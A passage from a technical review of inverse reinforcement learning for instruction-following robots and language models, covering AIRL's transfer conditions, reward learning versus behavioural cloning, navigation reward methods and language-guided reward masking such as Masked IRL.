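AIRL, the method behind LangGoalIRL, avoids this flat reward and also separates the reward g from the shaping part h. Fu and colleagues, in the work that introduced AIRL, prove that g survives any change in the dynamics if it depends only on the state and some further conditions hold. Suppose the true reward r(s) and the learned reward g(s) lead to the same policy in the training environment. By the general result on ambiguity, they can differ only by

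g(s) − r(s) = γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for some function Φ. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. If the robot can go from the hall to the kitchen or to the bedroom, Φ must therefore be the same for both rooms. Repeating this argument for every state can force Φ to be the same everywhere, in which case g differs from r only by a constant.

The argument works if a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Fu and colleagues call this condition decomposability.

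A robot that moves one square at every step on a floor tiled like a chessboard violates this condition. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link connects the two colours. Suppose Φ is 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones, with a discount factor of 0.9. The learned reward is then too low by 1 on black squares and too high by 0.9 on white ones. These errors cancel as long as the robot has to alternate between colours. But if another robot is allowed to stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect an extra 0.9 at every step. Letting the robot stand still during training would have linked the two colours and ruled out this reward.

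Kang lists four restrictions behind the guarantee: the true reward and both of AIRL's networks depend only on states, actions have certain outcomes, the states are connected in the required way, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If outcomes are uncertain, the expert's actions also have to differ enough in where they lead on average. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that even decomposability can hold while AIRL fails to recover the reward. It proposes a replacement condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state:

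rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In plain terms, the environment must not contain two or more separate parts that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose a robot can wait in the hall or go through one-way doors into a kitchen and a bedroom. All three rooms are linked, but the rank condition fails. An ordinary house, where robots can leave rooms again, would satisfy it.

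In experiments without language, AIRL's learned reward worked in a changed maze only when it depended on the state alone. Fu and colleagues trained AIRL in a maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left, then changed the maze so that it had to pass on the right, and trained a new agent on the frozen reward. With a state-only reward, the agent scored −8.82, almost as well as an agent with the true reward (−8.45). With a reward that also took the action as input, it scored −31.2, slightly worse than the policy GAIL had learned in the original maze, used without retraining (−29.9). The state-action reward had encouraged the agent to take the original path, which was now blocked.

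They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3. With the reward that also depended on actions, it scored −41.4. It scored 315.5 with the true reward, so the transfer was far from perfect.

A state-only reward cannot express a preference between actions that lead to the same state. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, with no change of environment, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 and the version with actions scored 1,839.

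LC-RL's network doesn't take the action as input, so it meets the most important of these conditions. LangGoalIRL's reward does, which puts it outside the guarantee. Its g can absorb any shaping terms that should have gone into h. With certain outcomes, such a reward has the form

g(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the state that action a led to during training. If turning left in the hall led towards the kitchen, g may contain a bonus for turning left, and the bonus remains when the kitchen is on the right.

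How much this matters depends on how the network represents an action. In Room-to-Room, an action is a choice between neighbouring viewpoints. If the network identifies each choice by what lies in that direction, the bonus for going towards the kitchen still applies when the kitchen is in a different place, and the shaping terms can still cancel in a new building. LangGoalIRL's reward may therefore transfer better than the theory guarantees, but only a test with a frozen reward could establish this.

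### What several environments reveal

Observing the expert in several environments is another way to remove the ambiguity, besides leaving the action out of the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the unknowns that remain with a single environment when the reward may depend on both state and action. In a house with 2,400 states and four actions, the reward has 9,600 values. The expert's policy gives four probabilities per state, but they add up to 1, so only three are independent. The policy therefore provides 7,200 independent values, which leaves 2,400 unknowns, one per state. More demonstrations in the same house don't reduce this number, because the count already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

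A second environment with different dynamics can settle these unknowns. Any wrong reward has to explain the expert's behaviour in both environments A and B, so its error must satisfy

Φ_A(s) − γ E_A[Φ_A(s′)] = Φ_B(s) − γ E_B[Φ_B(s′)]

for every state and action, where E_A and E_B average over the next state in each environment. That gives 9,600 equations for only 4,800 unknowns. If the two environments are identical, setting Φ_A equal to Φ_B solves all of them and nothing is gained. If they are different enough, only constant functions remain, and the reward is known up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that observing the expert under two different discount factors has the same effect, since it helps to separate the reward a person gets now from the rewards they expect later.

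With a limited number of demonstrations, the environments need to differ by more than a little. If house B is almost a copy of house A, the equations barely distinguish some wrong rewards from the right one, and small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the reward. Each environment leaves some changes to the reward undetermined. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure how much environments differ by the angles between these sets of changes. They prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments give a reward that transfers to any dynamics. With demonstrations from one environment, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

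*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learned rewards work in new environments, using small random environments with 20 states and five actions, without language. Each method received 100 demonstrations. Methods that learned a reward then computed a new policy for each of 1,000 unseen environments, while imitation methods used the policy they had already learned. The table shows the loss relative to the expert in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the evenly diverse training sets, all ten environments differ strongly from one another, while the unevenly diverse sets mix similar and very different ones.

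| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME (imitation), several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did slightly worse than cloning, even though the reward learner could plan again in each test environment, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer. GAIL's discriminator did worst, which fits the argument that a discriminator provides little information about the goal once the imitator is good.

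With demonstrations from ten evenly diverse environments, inverse reinforcement learning had about a fifth of the loss of behavioral cloning. RIME, which imitates experts from several environments and doesn't plan anew, did almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from the variety of the data. In the unevenly diverse sets, inverse reinforcement learning barely beat cloning when it took the environments in turn, probably because many of the demonstrations revealed the same things. It did clearly better when the learner could choose the environment for each demonstration.

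In a further test with 100 random mazes, the learner that chose its environments needed 20 demonstrations to match one that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. The first learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning is hard in these environments because the reward could depend on the action as well as the state. LC-RL's network is much more constrained, since its output doesn't depend on the action and it has to fit many houses at once.

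Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but did not affect the expert's behaviour in any training environment, so more demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce it. A few demonstrations in an unusual house may therefore help a household robot more than many in houses like those already in the data.

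## Whether a learned reward beats cloning on the same data

A reward fitted to demonstrations cannot contain more information about what people want than the demonstrations do. If a reward learner beats cloning on the same pairs of instructions and demonstrations, there are three likely reasons. It may have learned how the environment works, through practice or from a map. The reward may be a simpler function than the policy, so the same data are enough to learn it well. Or the reward learner may have used behaviour that cloning ignores, such as the agent's failures or demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction.

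Experiments in simulated houses usually mix these sources of gain. Text generation largely removes the first one. When a language model adds a word, the next state is just the old text plus that word, so practising writing teaches the model nothing new about its environment.

### When the two routes coincide

Developers of language models usually train a reward first and then a policy, although they could fit the policy directly to the same data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the longer route tends to work better. Their data are preferences rather than demonstrations: each example has a prompt, an answer τ⁺ that someone preferred and an answer τ⁻ that they rejected. A standard model of such choices is

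P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ(R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The two-step route finds the reward R that makes the recorded choices most probable, and then the policy that maximises E[R(τ)] + H(π), where H is the entropy. The direct route replaces R with the policy's own log-probability of the answer,

R_π(τ) = Σ log π(a | s),

and fits the policy in one step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, works roughly this way.

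Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes give the same policy, regardless of the amount of data, if the optimisation is exact and the reward network can represent exactly the rewards R_π that come from the available policies. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of some policy π̂, which the direct route also finds. The second step gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), which is π̂(τ) again. For example, if π̂ gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, and exponentiating those returns 0.8 and 0.2.

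They prove a similar result for demonstrations, using a simplified version of the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). This version treats the expert's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected, much as a discriminator would. The update is the cloning update plus a term that pushes down the model's own answers. On average, that term is zero. Suppose the model gives one answer probability p and the other 1 − p. The derivatives of the two log-probabilities are 1/p and −1/(1 − p), and their average over the model's answers is

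p · (1/p) − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 0.

The negative examples cancel out because the probabilities already add up to 1. The proof covers only a linear version of self-play, so the original method could still differ from cloning. But the proof shows that comparing expert answers with the model's own isn't enough to produce a gain.

### When judging is easier than acting

In experiments, the two-step route did better anyway. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise text, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both routes. The reward network was the same model with one extra layer. In the two-step version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward network ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new preference pair. When GPT-4o compared the results, the two-step route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher,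 and the gap stayed about the same with less data.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so the data are enough to learn a fairly good judge but not an equally good writer. They use a maze as an example. A learner can infer the reward from some paths that reach the goal without passing through walls, as long as it knows these paths are better than anything else, but to learn the policy it needs data that show the best direction in every cell.

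The same reasoning applies to a robot in a house. Suppose a command refers to one of 50 objects and the house has 200 squares. A planner with a map turns each of the 50 possible goals into a policy, so there are only 50 policies to choose from. A policy learned directly has to choose one of four directions on each square, which gives 4²⁰⁰ possible policies. In Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 3.9 for 50 policies and 277 for 4²⁰⁰. A neural network doesn't learn each square separately, so the real difference is much smaller, but learning the goal should still take fewer demonstrations.

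Let 𝓡 be a set of simple rewards and Π(𝓡) the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the networks can represent the solutions exactly, learning a reward from 𝓡 and then optimising it gives the same policy as searching Π(𝓡) directly for the policy that best fits the data. Cloning would therefore do just as well if it searched only Π(𝓡), but they know of no practical way to restrict it to that set other than learning a reward first. LC-RL takes this approach in the houses, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations over policies that are optimal for some reward network.

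The reward and policy networks in the summary experiment were about the same size, so the reward network could also have learned a very complicated function. The explanation assumes that neural networks tend to find simple functions from less data when simple functions fit. Swamy and colleagues support this with several tests:

- Reward networks much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as networks of the policy's size, so judging summaries seems to be fairly simple.
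- Nearly tripling the number of summaries that the policy practised on barely helped, which is evidence against practice being valuable by itself.
- With summaries of only two words, where writing is hardly more complex than judging, the gain shrank to about one point.
- When they scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference, the gain disappeared. A perfect judge would need to know the reference text, and a writer who knew it could simply copy it.

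The explanation predicts the last two results, although two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement. Nobody measured how complex the rewards and policies were, and all the tests involve summaries. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered. They also expect the gap to disappear with enough data.

Preferences are also more informative than the demonstrations used in most instruction-following work, because each pair includes an answer that a person rejected. Learning a reward from demonstrations requires negative examples from another source, and errors in those examples could cancel the benefit of learning a simpler function.

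If the explanation carries over to robots, learning a reward should help most with goal commands that require long routes. It should help less with route instructions, because they already name most of the actions and a reward would have to check each one. The results fit this pattern. LC-RL far outperformed cloning on commands like "go to X", while LangGoalIRL's base method only slightly outperformed it on written directions. But LC-RL also had a map, so this is weak evidence for the explanation.

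### Rewards for following directions

Two systems for Room-to-Room, a dataset of written directions through photographed buildings, derive a reward from paired instructions and paths. Both also use the true distance to the goal.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, train a "matching critic" to reproduce the human-written instruction from the demonstrated path, then freeze it. When the agent is given an instruction ℓ and takes a path τ, its learned reward is p(ℓ | τ), the probability the critic assigns to the instruction given the path, adjusted for the instruction's length. A path past the wrong rooms should make the instruction improbable and so earn a low reward.

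Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (RCM) starts with cloning and then switches to reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a reward for getting closer to the true goal, plus 1 if it stops within 3 metres of it. RCM adds the matching reward with a weight of 2.

*Soft Expert Reward Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Wu and Shen, 2020) rewards the agent for behavior that resembles the demonstrations. It uses a neural network with fixed random weights and trains a smaller network to predict the first network's outputs on the expert's images, instructions and actions. The predictions should be accurate for examples like the expert's and poor for others. The agent gets +2 if the prediction error is below a threshold and −2 otherwise.

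This similarity reward needs no negative examples, because the small network must match particular outputs and can't succeed by scoring everything highly. However, nothing in its training specifically teaches it to detect a good path paired with the wrong instruction. The system, Soft Expert Reward Learning (SERL), adds a second reward for the progress the agent predicts it has made. The agent learns to predict progress from true distances, so only the similarity reward comes from the pairs alone. Both rewards have a weight of 0.1 and supplement a reward for approaching and reaching the true goal.

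The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| System | Training | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | Cloning only | 66.9 | 37.7 |
| RCM | With the true-distance reward | 67.6 | 40.6 |
| RCM | With the matching reward as well | 67.4 | 42.5 |
| SERL | Cloning with the true-distance reward | 66 | 49 |
| SERL | With the similarity reward | 66 | 52 |
| SERL | With the progress reward instead | 67 | 53 |
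| SERL | With both | 69 | 56 |

RCM's full system beats cloning by 4.8 points in unseen buildings, with 2.9 points coming from the true-distance reward and 1.9 from the learned reward. With 2,349 test instructions, each percentage has a standard error of about one point, and results also vary between training runs, so the 1.9-point gain is uncertain. The researchers also tuned their settings on the same sets of buildings they used for these comparisons.

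Training with the matching reward alone was unstable, and one example suggests a reason. An agent that should have stopped in a laundry room took mostly correct steps but stopped 5.5 metres away, and the critic scored it 0.54. Another agent followed its instruction perfectly and scored 0.53. Since the score covers the whole instruction, failing to follow the last few words may not lower it much, even though the run's success depends on stopping in the right place.

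SERL's similarity reward adds three points in unseen buildings, but its baseline was rather weak. The baseline is a re-implementation of Tan and colleagues' system, and they had reported 52% for the original. The similarity reward alone therefore only brings the re-implementation up to the published result. In separate test buildings, full SERL reached 53%, compared with 51% for the original system. SERL has no cloning-only version, so it can't show how a learned reward compares with cloning.

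The matching critic was more useful for choosing among the agent's own attempts. Wang, Huang and colleagues let the agent practise in the unseen buildings with instructions but no demonstrations or goal locations. For each instruction, the agent made ten attempts and then imitated the one the critic rated highest. Its success rate rose from 42.5% to 61.3%. The same procedure in the training buildings shortened the agent's routes but left its success rate in unseen buildings almost unchanged, at 42.8%.

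This is good evidence that the critic's ratings contain useful information, since the agent had no other signal of which attempts were better. But the cloned agent didn't practise in those buildings. A control agent that imitated a randomly chosen attempt would have separated the critic's contribution from the benefits of familiarity with the buildings.

### Prompts and reference answers

In text models, a prompt and a reference answer play the roles of the instruction and the demonstration, and cloning means training the model to predict the reference answer word by word. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with inverse reinforcement learning on the same fixed data. Their main method minimises

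L = E_expert[λ (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′))² − log π(a | s)],

where v(s) is a learned estimate of the value of the text so far. With λ = 0, only the cloning loss remains. The expression inside the square is the reward implied by the policy, and v has the same role as the function Φ in the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. The method therefore favours policies that a small reward can explain. It also links the model's choices at successive words, which cloning treats separately.

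Wulfmeier and colleagues report that inverse reinforcement learning gave T5 models small but notable gains over cloning on several tasks, including summarization and school mathematics. The gains were clearest in mathematics, and the models' answers were also more varied. The comparison is unusually clean because neither method samples new text during training, so interaction can't explain these results. However, the extra term in the inverse reinforcement learning objective may help simply by preventing overfitting, which would not require the learned reward to be useful by itself.

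More recent work uses learned rewards to train models that reason before they answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to distinguish the model's answers from the expert's, while *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from the expert's reasoning as well. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses only final answers. Its judge is a separate language model that estimates the probability that an answer is a reference, and this probability is the policy's only reward. The judge is not given the reasoning, so the policy must learn on its own which reasoning leads to good answers.

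The method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), matched training with an exact answer check on four-digit multiplication. In another task, the model had to write a small program containing an arithmetic expression that combined given numbers to reach a given value. Cloning the reference answers reached about 45%. RAL with a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than training with the exact check after 4,000 steps.

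The arithmetic task fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation well, since checking an expression takes one calculation, while finding it may take a long search. But RAL also had several advantages. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the versions with an exact check, and its judge had knowledge from earlier training. The reference answers contained no reasoning for cloning to imitate, whereas RAL's policy could practise reasoning. The result shows that a learned reward can replace a programmed one on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence that learning a reward uses the same information better than cloning does.

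### What each method had to work with

Demonstrations show what happened after each action, but cloning doesn't use this information because it only learns to predict the actions. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the LIBERO robot data to train a "world model", which predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. The policy then practises inside this model and earns more reward the closer the predicted images are to those in a successful demonstration.

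In one reported result, 400 steps of practice in a learned world model beat a strong cloning baseline trained for 150,000 steps. The 400 steps exclude the earlier training of the policy and the world model, so the comparison doesn't account for total training effort. The method shows that some practice is possible without a real robot or a hand-built simulator, but its reward measures similarity to one recorded outcome and is not a learned reward for the instruction.

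The next table lists the advantages that each reward learner had over the version without its learned reward.

| Reward learner | Extra practice in training | Map or true goal distance | Extra help at test time | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL with exact planning | None | Full map | Planning with a map | Cloning received only local images and the robot's direction and load |
| LC-RL with DQN | None | Map in training | Practice in each test house | The same |
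| LangGoalIRL, base method | 1 million steps | None | None | Weak cloning baseline |
| LangGoalIRL with practice in unseen buildings | 1 million steps | None | Another 1 million steps | Generated instructions |
| RCM, matching reward | None | None, both had the distance | None | One more weight to tune |
| SERL, similarity reward | None | None, both had the distance | None | Baseline below the published result |
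| CounterAlign | None | None | None | 3.7 times as many parameters in training |
| Offline method of Wulfmeier and colleagues | None | None | None | One more weight to tune |
| RAL | Many sampled answers | None | None | Larger judge in some runs |

CounterAlign and the offline text method come closest to a fair comparison of learned rewards and cloning on the same data. Kondoh and colleagues used no new robot data, so CounterAlign's gains over cloning support the idea that a learned reward can make fuller use of scarce demonstrations, though with more computation.

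The comparisons within RCM and SERL are fair in a narrower sense. Both versions of each system practised with the true distance, so the comparisons test whether a learned reward adds anything to a programmed one. It seems to add two or three points, though the gain may be due to chance in one case and the baseline is doubtful in the other.

For LangGoalIRL, the fairest comparison is between cloning and the base method, which Zhou and Small describe as only slightly better. The full system's generator learns from the same pairs, so cloning could have used it too. The result after practice in the unseen buildings doesn't compare the methods on the same data, because the cloned agent never practised there.

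LC-RL's large lead is the hardest to interpret. Its reward came from the same demonstrations, but its planner had a complete map of every test house. That advantage is reasonable for a robot whose owner has a floor plan, but a cloned policy could also take a floor plan as input, and Fu and colleagues didn't test one that did. LC-RL's failure without a map doesn't show whether a learned reward beats cloning either, because poor exploration explains much of that failure.

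Villin and colleagues compared reward learning and cloning more cleanly, in small environments without language. The reward learner beat cloning only when it had demonstrations from several environments.

None of the navigation comparisons in the table includes an otherwise identical cloned agent that practises for the same number of steps with corrections from the route planner. Such an agent would be a natural baseline for LangGoalIRL, because the simulator can compute the right action from any viewpoint. In SimpleVLN, practice with these corrections improved a cloned policy without a learned reward.

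## When the instruction and the demonstration leave the goal ambiguous

Practice and corrections can make an agent better at reaching a goal, but they don't help if the data fit several goals equally well. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug across a table. A laptop sits on the table and a person stands next to it. The user says "stay away" and demonstrates a path that curves around the laptop.

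The command "stay away" doesn't specify whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person. The demonstrated path is also ambiguous, because the user may want the mug far from the laptop, close to the person or, if the arm rises on the way, far from the table. Together, the command and the path leave fewer possibilities. The command rules out wanting the mug close to the person, and a path that passes right by the person makes it unlikely that the user wants to avoid them. That leaves the laptop, and also the table if the arm rose, as possible things to avoid.

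A clear command can still lead to the wrong reward. Suppose the user says "stay away from the laptop", but a person stood right behind the laptop in all the demonstrations. A network could then learn from this spurious correlation to avoid the person. Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, uses language models to address both spurious correlations and vague commands.

### Marking what the reward should ignore

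Masked IRL fits a maximum-entropy reward, as LC-RL does, but its network receives a 19-dimensional state instead of images. The state has three numbers for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

Because an arm moves continuously, Z becomes an integral over all possible trajectories. Masked IRL estimates it by importance sampling. It draws N trajectories τⱼ from a distribution with known probability density q and computes

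Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for some trajectories being more likely to be sampled than others. The loss for a demonstration τ is log Z − R(τ). If three sampled trajectories with equal q have returns of 2, 1 and 0, their weights in the gradient are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so training mostly lowers the reward of the trajectory that currently scores highest. The samples are negative examples, but they cannot distinguish the laptop from the person if the two are always in the same place.

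Hwang and colleagues get the missing information from a language model. They give GPT-4o the command and a description of the 19 dimensions, and ask which ones matter. The answer is a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if dimension j is relevant and 0 otherwise. For "stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and the other 13 dimensions as irrelevant.

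Training then penalises the network if its reward changes when an irrelevant dimension changes:

L_mask = E Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, ℓ) − r(s, ℓ)|.

The average E is over the training examples, and the first sum runs over the states in a trajectory. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with dimension j increased by a random amount between 0 and 1. The total loss is L_IRL + λ L_mask, where λ is 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot.

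Suppose one reward gives 0.4 per unit of distance from the laptop and another gives 0.4 per unit of distance from the person. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so L_IRL is the same for both. If the noise moves the person 0.5 units directly away from the hand, the second reward rises by 0.2, which adds a penalty of 2 to the loss when λ is 10. The first reward doesn't change, so it has no penalty. The reward for avoiding the laptop therefore has the lower total loss.

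### Why a penalty tolerates wrong masks

A simpler option is to set the irrelevant dimensions to zero. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can't learn to avoid the laptop, however clearly the demonstrations show this behavior.

With the penalty, the network still receives the laptop's position. If using it lowers L_IRL by 3 and adds 2 in penalties, training still favours using it. Strong enough evidence from the demonstrations can therefore outweigh a wrong mask, unless λ is so large that the penalty has almost the same effect as deletion.

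In simulation, deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially when there were many demonstrations. Masked IRL matched or beat LC-RL with both kinds of mask.

### How much data the masks save

The simulated users had preferences about five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. Each feature could have a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the one in which every weight is 0. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of these preferences and then fine-tuned on 30 others.

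The main measure of success was the win rate, which is how often the learned reward scores the better of two new trajectories higher, as judged by the true reward. Masked IRL did well with five demonstrations per preference. LC-RL needed 4.7 times as much data on average for comparable performance, though the paper's abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum. The version that deletes inputs needed up to 33% more data than Masked IRL.

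The LC-RL in this comparison has the same network as Masked IRL and also uses importance sampling, so the experiment isolates the effect of the masks. The experiment doesn't test Fu and colleagues' original method, which uses exact planning. The masks also contain knowledge from GPT-4o's training that isn't in the demonstrations, so Masked IRL doesn't just extract more from the same data.

The 30 new preferences came with their own demonstrations for fine-tuning, so the simulation shows how quickly the reward adapts to a new preference, not whether it works for a new command without demonstrations.

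Hwang and colleagues addressed the second question with a test on a real robot. Two experts guided the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then tested the learned rewards on new preferences without further training. They used each reward to choose the highest-scoring trajectory from a test set and measured the regret, which is how far the true reward of that choice fell short of the best available. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's with masks from the language model and 59.4% lower with perfect masks, so mistakes in the masks still increased regret.

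These results are encouraging, but choosing from recorded trajectories is easier than planning. A planner can search for unusual paths that wrongly receive a high reward. LC-RL's small false peaks, which kept agents from exploring in the simulated houses, would hardly affect a win rate, because they rarely change which of two complete trajectories scores higher. The tests don't show whether an agent could learn by trial and error from a masked reward.

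### Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path

When a command is vague, Masked IRL first tries to clarify it. GPT-5 receives the command, a description of the scene, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It has to write a clearer command that explains why the demonstration differs from the shortest path.

Suppose the shortest path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and the demonstration passes 40 centimetres from it, while the distances from the table and the person are about the same on both paths. "Stay away" then probably refers to the laptop. Distance means little without this comparison, since an arm may stay a metre from the person just because the person is nowhere near the route.

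If the arm also rose well above the table, GPT-5 can return two commands, one for the laptop and one for the table. The system trains on both, although the user may have meant only one. The comparison also fails if the shortest path already satisfies the user. For example, a user who wants the arm to avoid the laptop has no reason to demonstrate a detour if the shortest path is already far from it.

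Hwang and colleagues tested this step on six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They made commands vague by leaving out either the object ("stay away") or the relation ("table"). The suggested clarifications included the right command in 76.4% of cases, with an average of 1.12 suggestions. A single random guess would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half of the time when the relation is missing.

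The next table shows the precision and recall of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of the dimensions a mask marked as relevant that really were, and recall is the share of the relevant dimensions that it marked.

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

With vague commands, GPT-4o mostly kept too many dimensions. This is fairly harmless, since the network isn't penalised for using them. Clarification removes many of these extra dimensions, but a wrong clarification can be worse than none. If GPT-5 wrongly interprets the command as referring to the table, the mask will mark the laptop as irrelevant. That may explain why recall fell slightly, although the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

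On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified commands had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with vague ones. Some of this gain comes from the test itself, because a reward function that receives only "table" has to give the same scores whether the user wants the mug close to the table or away from it. If it ranks two trajectories correctly for one of these users, it ranks them wrongly for the other, so its win rate averages 50% across the two.

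Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate round, but identifying that round requires already knowing what the users meant. The models trained on clarified commands were also tested on clarified commands, but a user who only says "stay away", without a demonstration, gives the system no path to compare.

### What people leave out

Masked IRL generated its vague commands with a program. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied 750 instructions written by people. They showed 50 participants videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person for each task.

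The instructions covered 95% of the necessary actions, objects and destinations for single-step tasks, but 74% for tasks with three or more steps. The share that participants specified directly, without leaving the listener to infer it from the scene, fell from 89% to 27%. One-word commands like "table" are therefore probably rare for simple tasks. Omissions become more common in longer tasks, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test their method on those. Xu and Wu counted only actions, objects and destinations, and people may well be less explicit about how they want a task done, such as how far the mug should stay from a laptop.

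Robots also have more trouble with missing information than with information they can get from the scene. Xu and Wu tested π0.5, the vision-language-action model that CounterAlign starts from, on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 38.0% of runs with full instructions, 35.2% when it had to identify the objects and destinations from descriptions, and 26.9% when the instruction left them out. The experiment tested a cloned policy, not a learned reward, but it suggests that filling in objects that the instruction omits is useful to work on.

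### Preferences about things that aren't on the list

A mask can only select from the dimensions the designer provided. Masked IRL has no dimension for the position of a phone on the table, so it can't represent a user's preference that depends on where the phone is. A symbolic system with a missing predicate has the same problem.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets users change the list. The user watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can then make three kinds of changes:

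- It can add a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and write the code that computes it.
- It can generalise a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics.
- It can remove features that don't matter for the task.

Maximum-entropy IRL then estimates the weight of each feature from the demonstrations. Using language for the features and demonstrations for their weights makes sense because people can name what matters more easily in a sentence than they can convey it through a path, but they can use a path to show how much distance is enough.

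The researchers compared the method, FLEX, with a version that starts from a long list of features and can only remove them. On a small grid, with scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the removal-only version scored 1.00 when removing a feature was enough. When the task also required adding a feature, it scored 0.43 and FLEX scored 1.00. The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so the results show that the operations work but don't show how often users need them.

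Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm, and FLEX learned the intended rewards from these corrections combined with expert demonstrations on a real arm. The participants chose their own wording, but the researchers had told them which preferences to express, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the language model's common sense handles widely shared preferences well but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

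A demonstration may not show how its goal applies to new objects. For example, keeping a mug away from a laptop fits both "avoid laptops" and "keep liquids away from electronics". *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to compare demonstrations with reference paths and summarise the user's intent. The learned reward then stays fixed. When a new object appears, the language model decides whether to treat it like one of the training objects or ignore it.

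For example, if the user packed a paintbrush, the robot treats modelling clay like the paintbrush when the summary is "pack art supplies", but ignores the clay when the summary is "set aside painting supplies". In simulations of four tasks with over 50 new objects, GIFT's win rate was 7% higher than the next best method's on the two simpler tasks and 20% higher on the two harder ones.

But a demonstration with a paintbrush fits both summaries, so the language model has to choose between them based on what it has learned about what people usually want. Amin and colleagues warn that language models may vary unpredictably in how general they make the intent, and GIFT cannot abstain when it is uncertain. Like the symbolic systems, GIFT receives descriptions of the objects instead of camera images.

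### What the user never said

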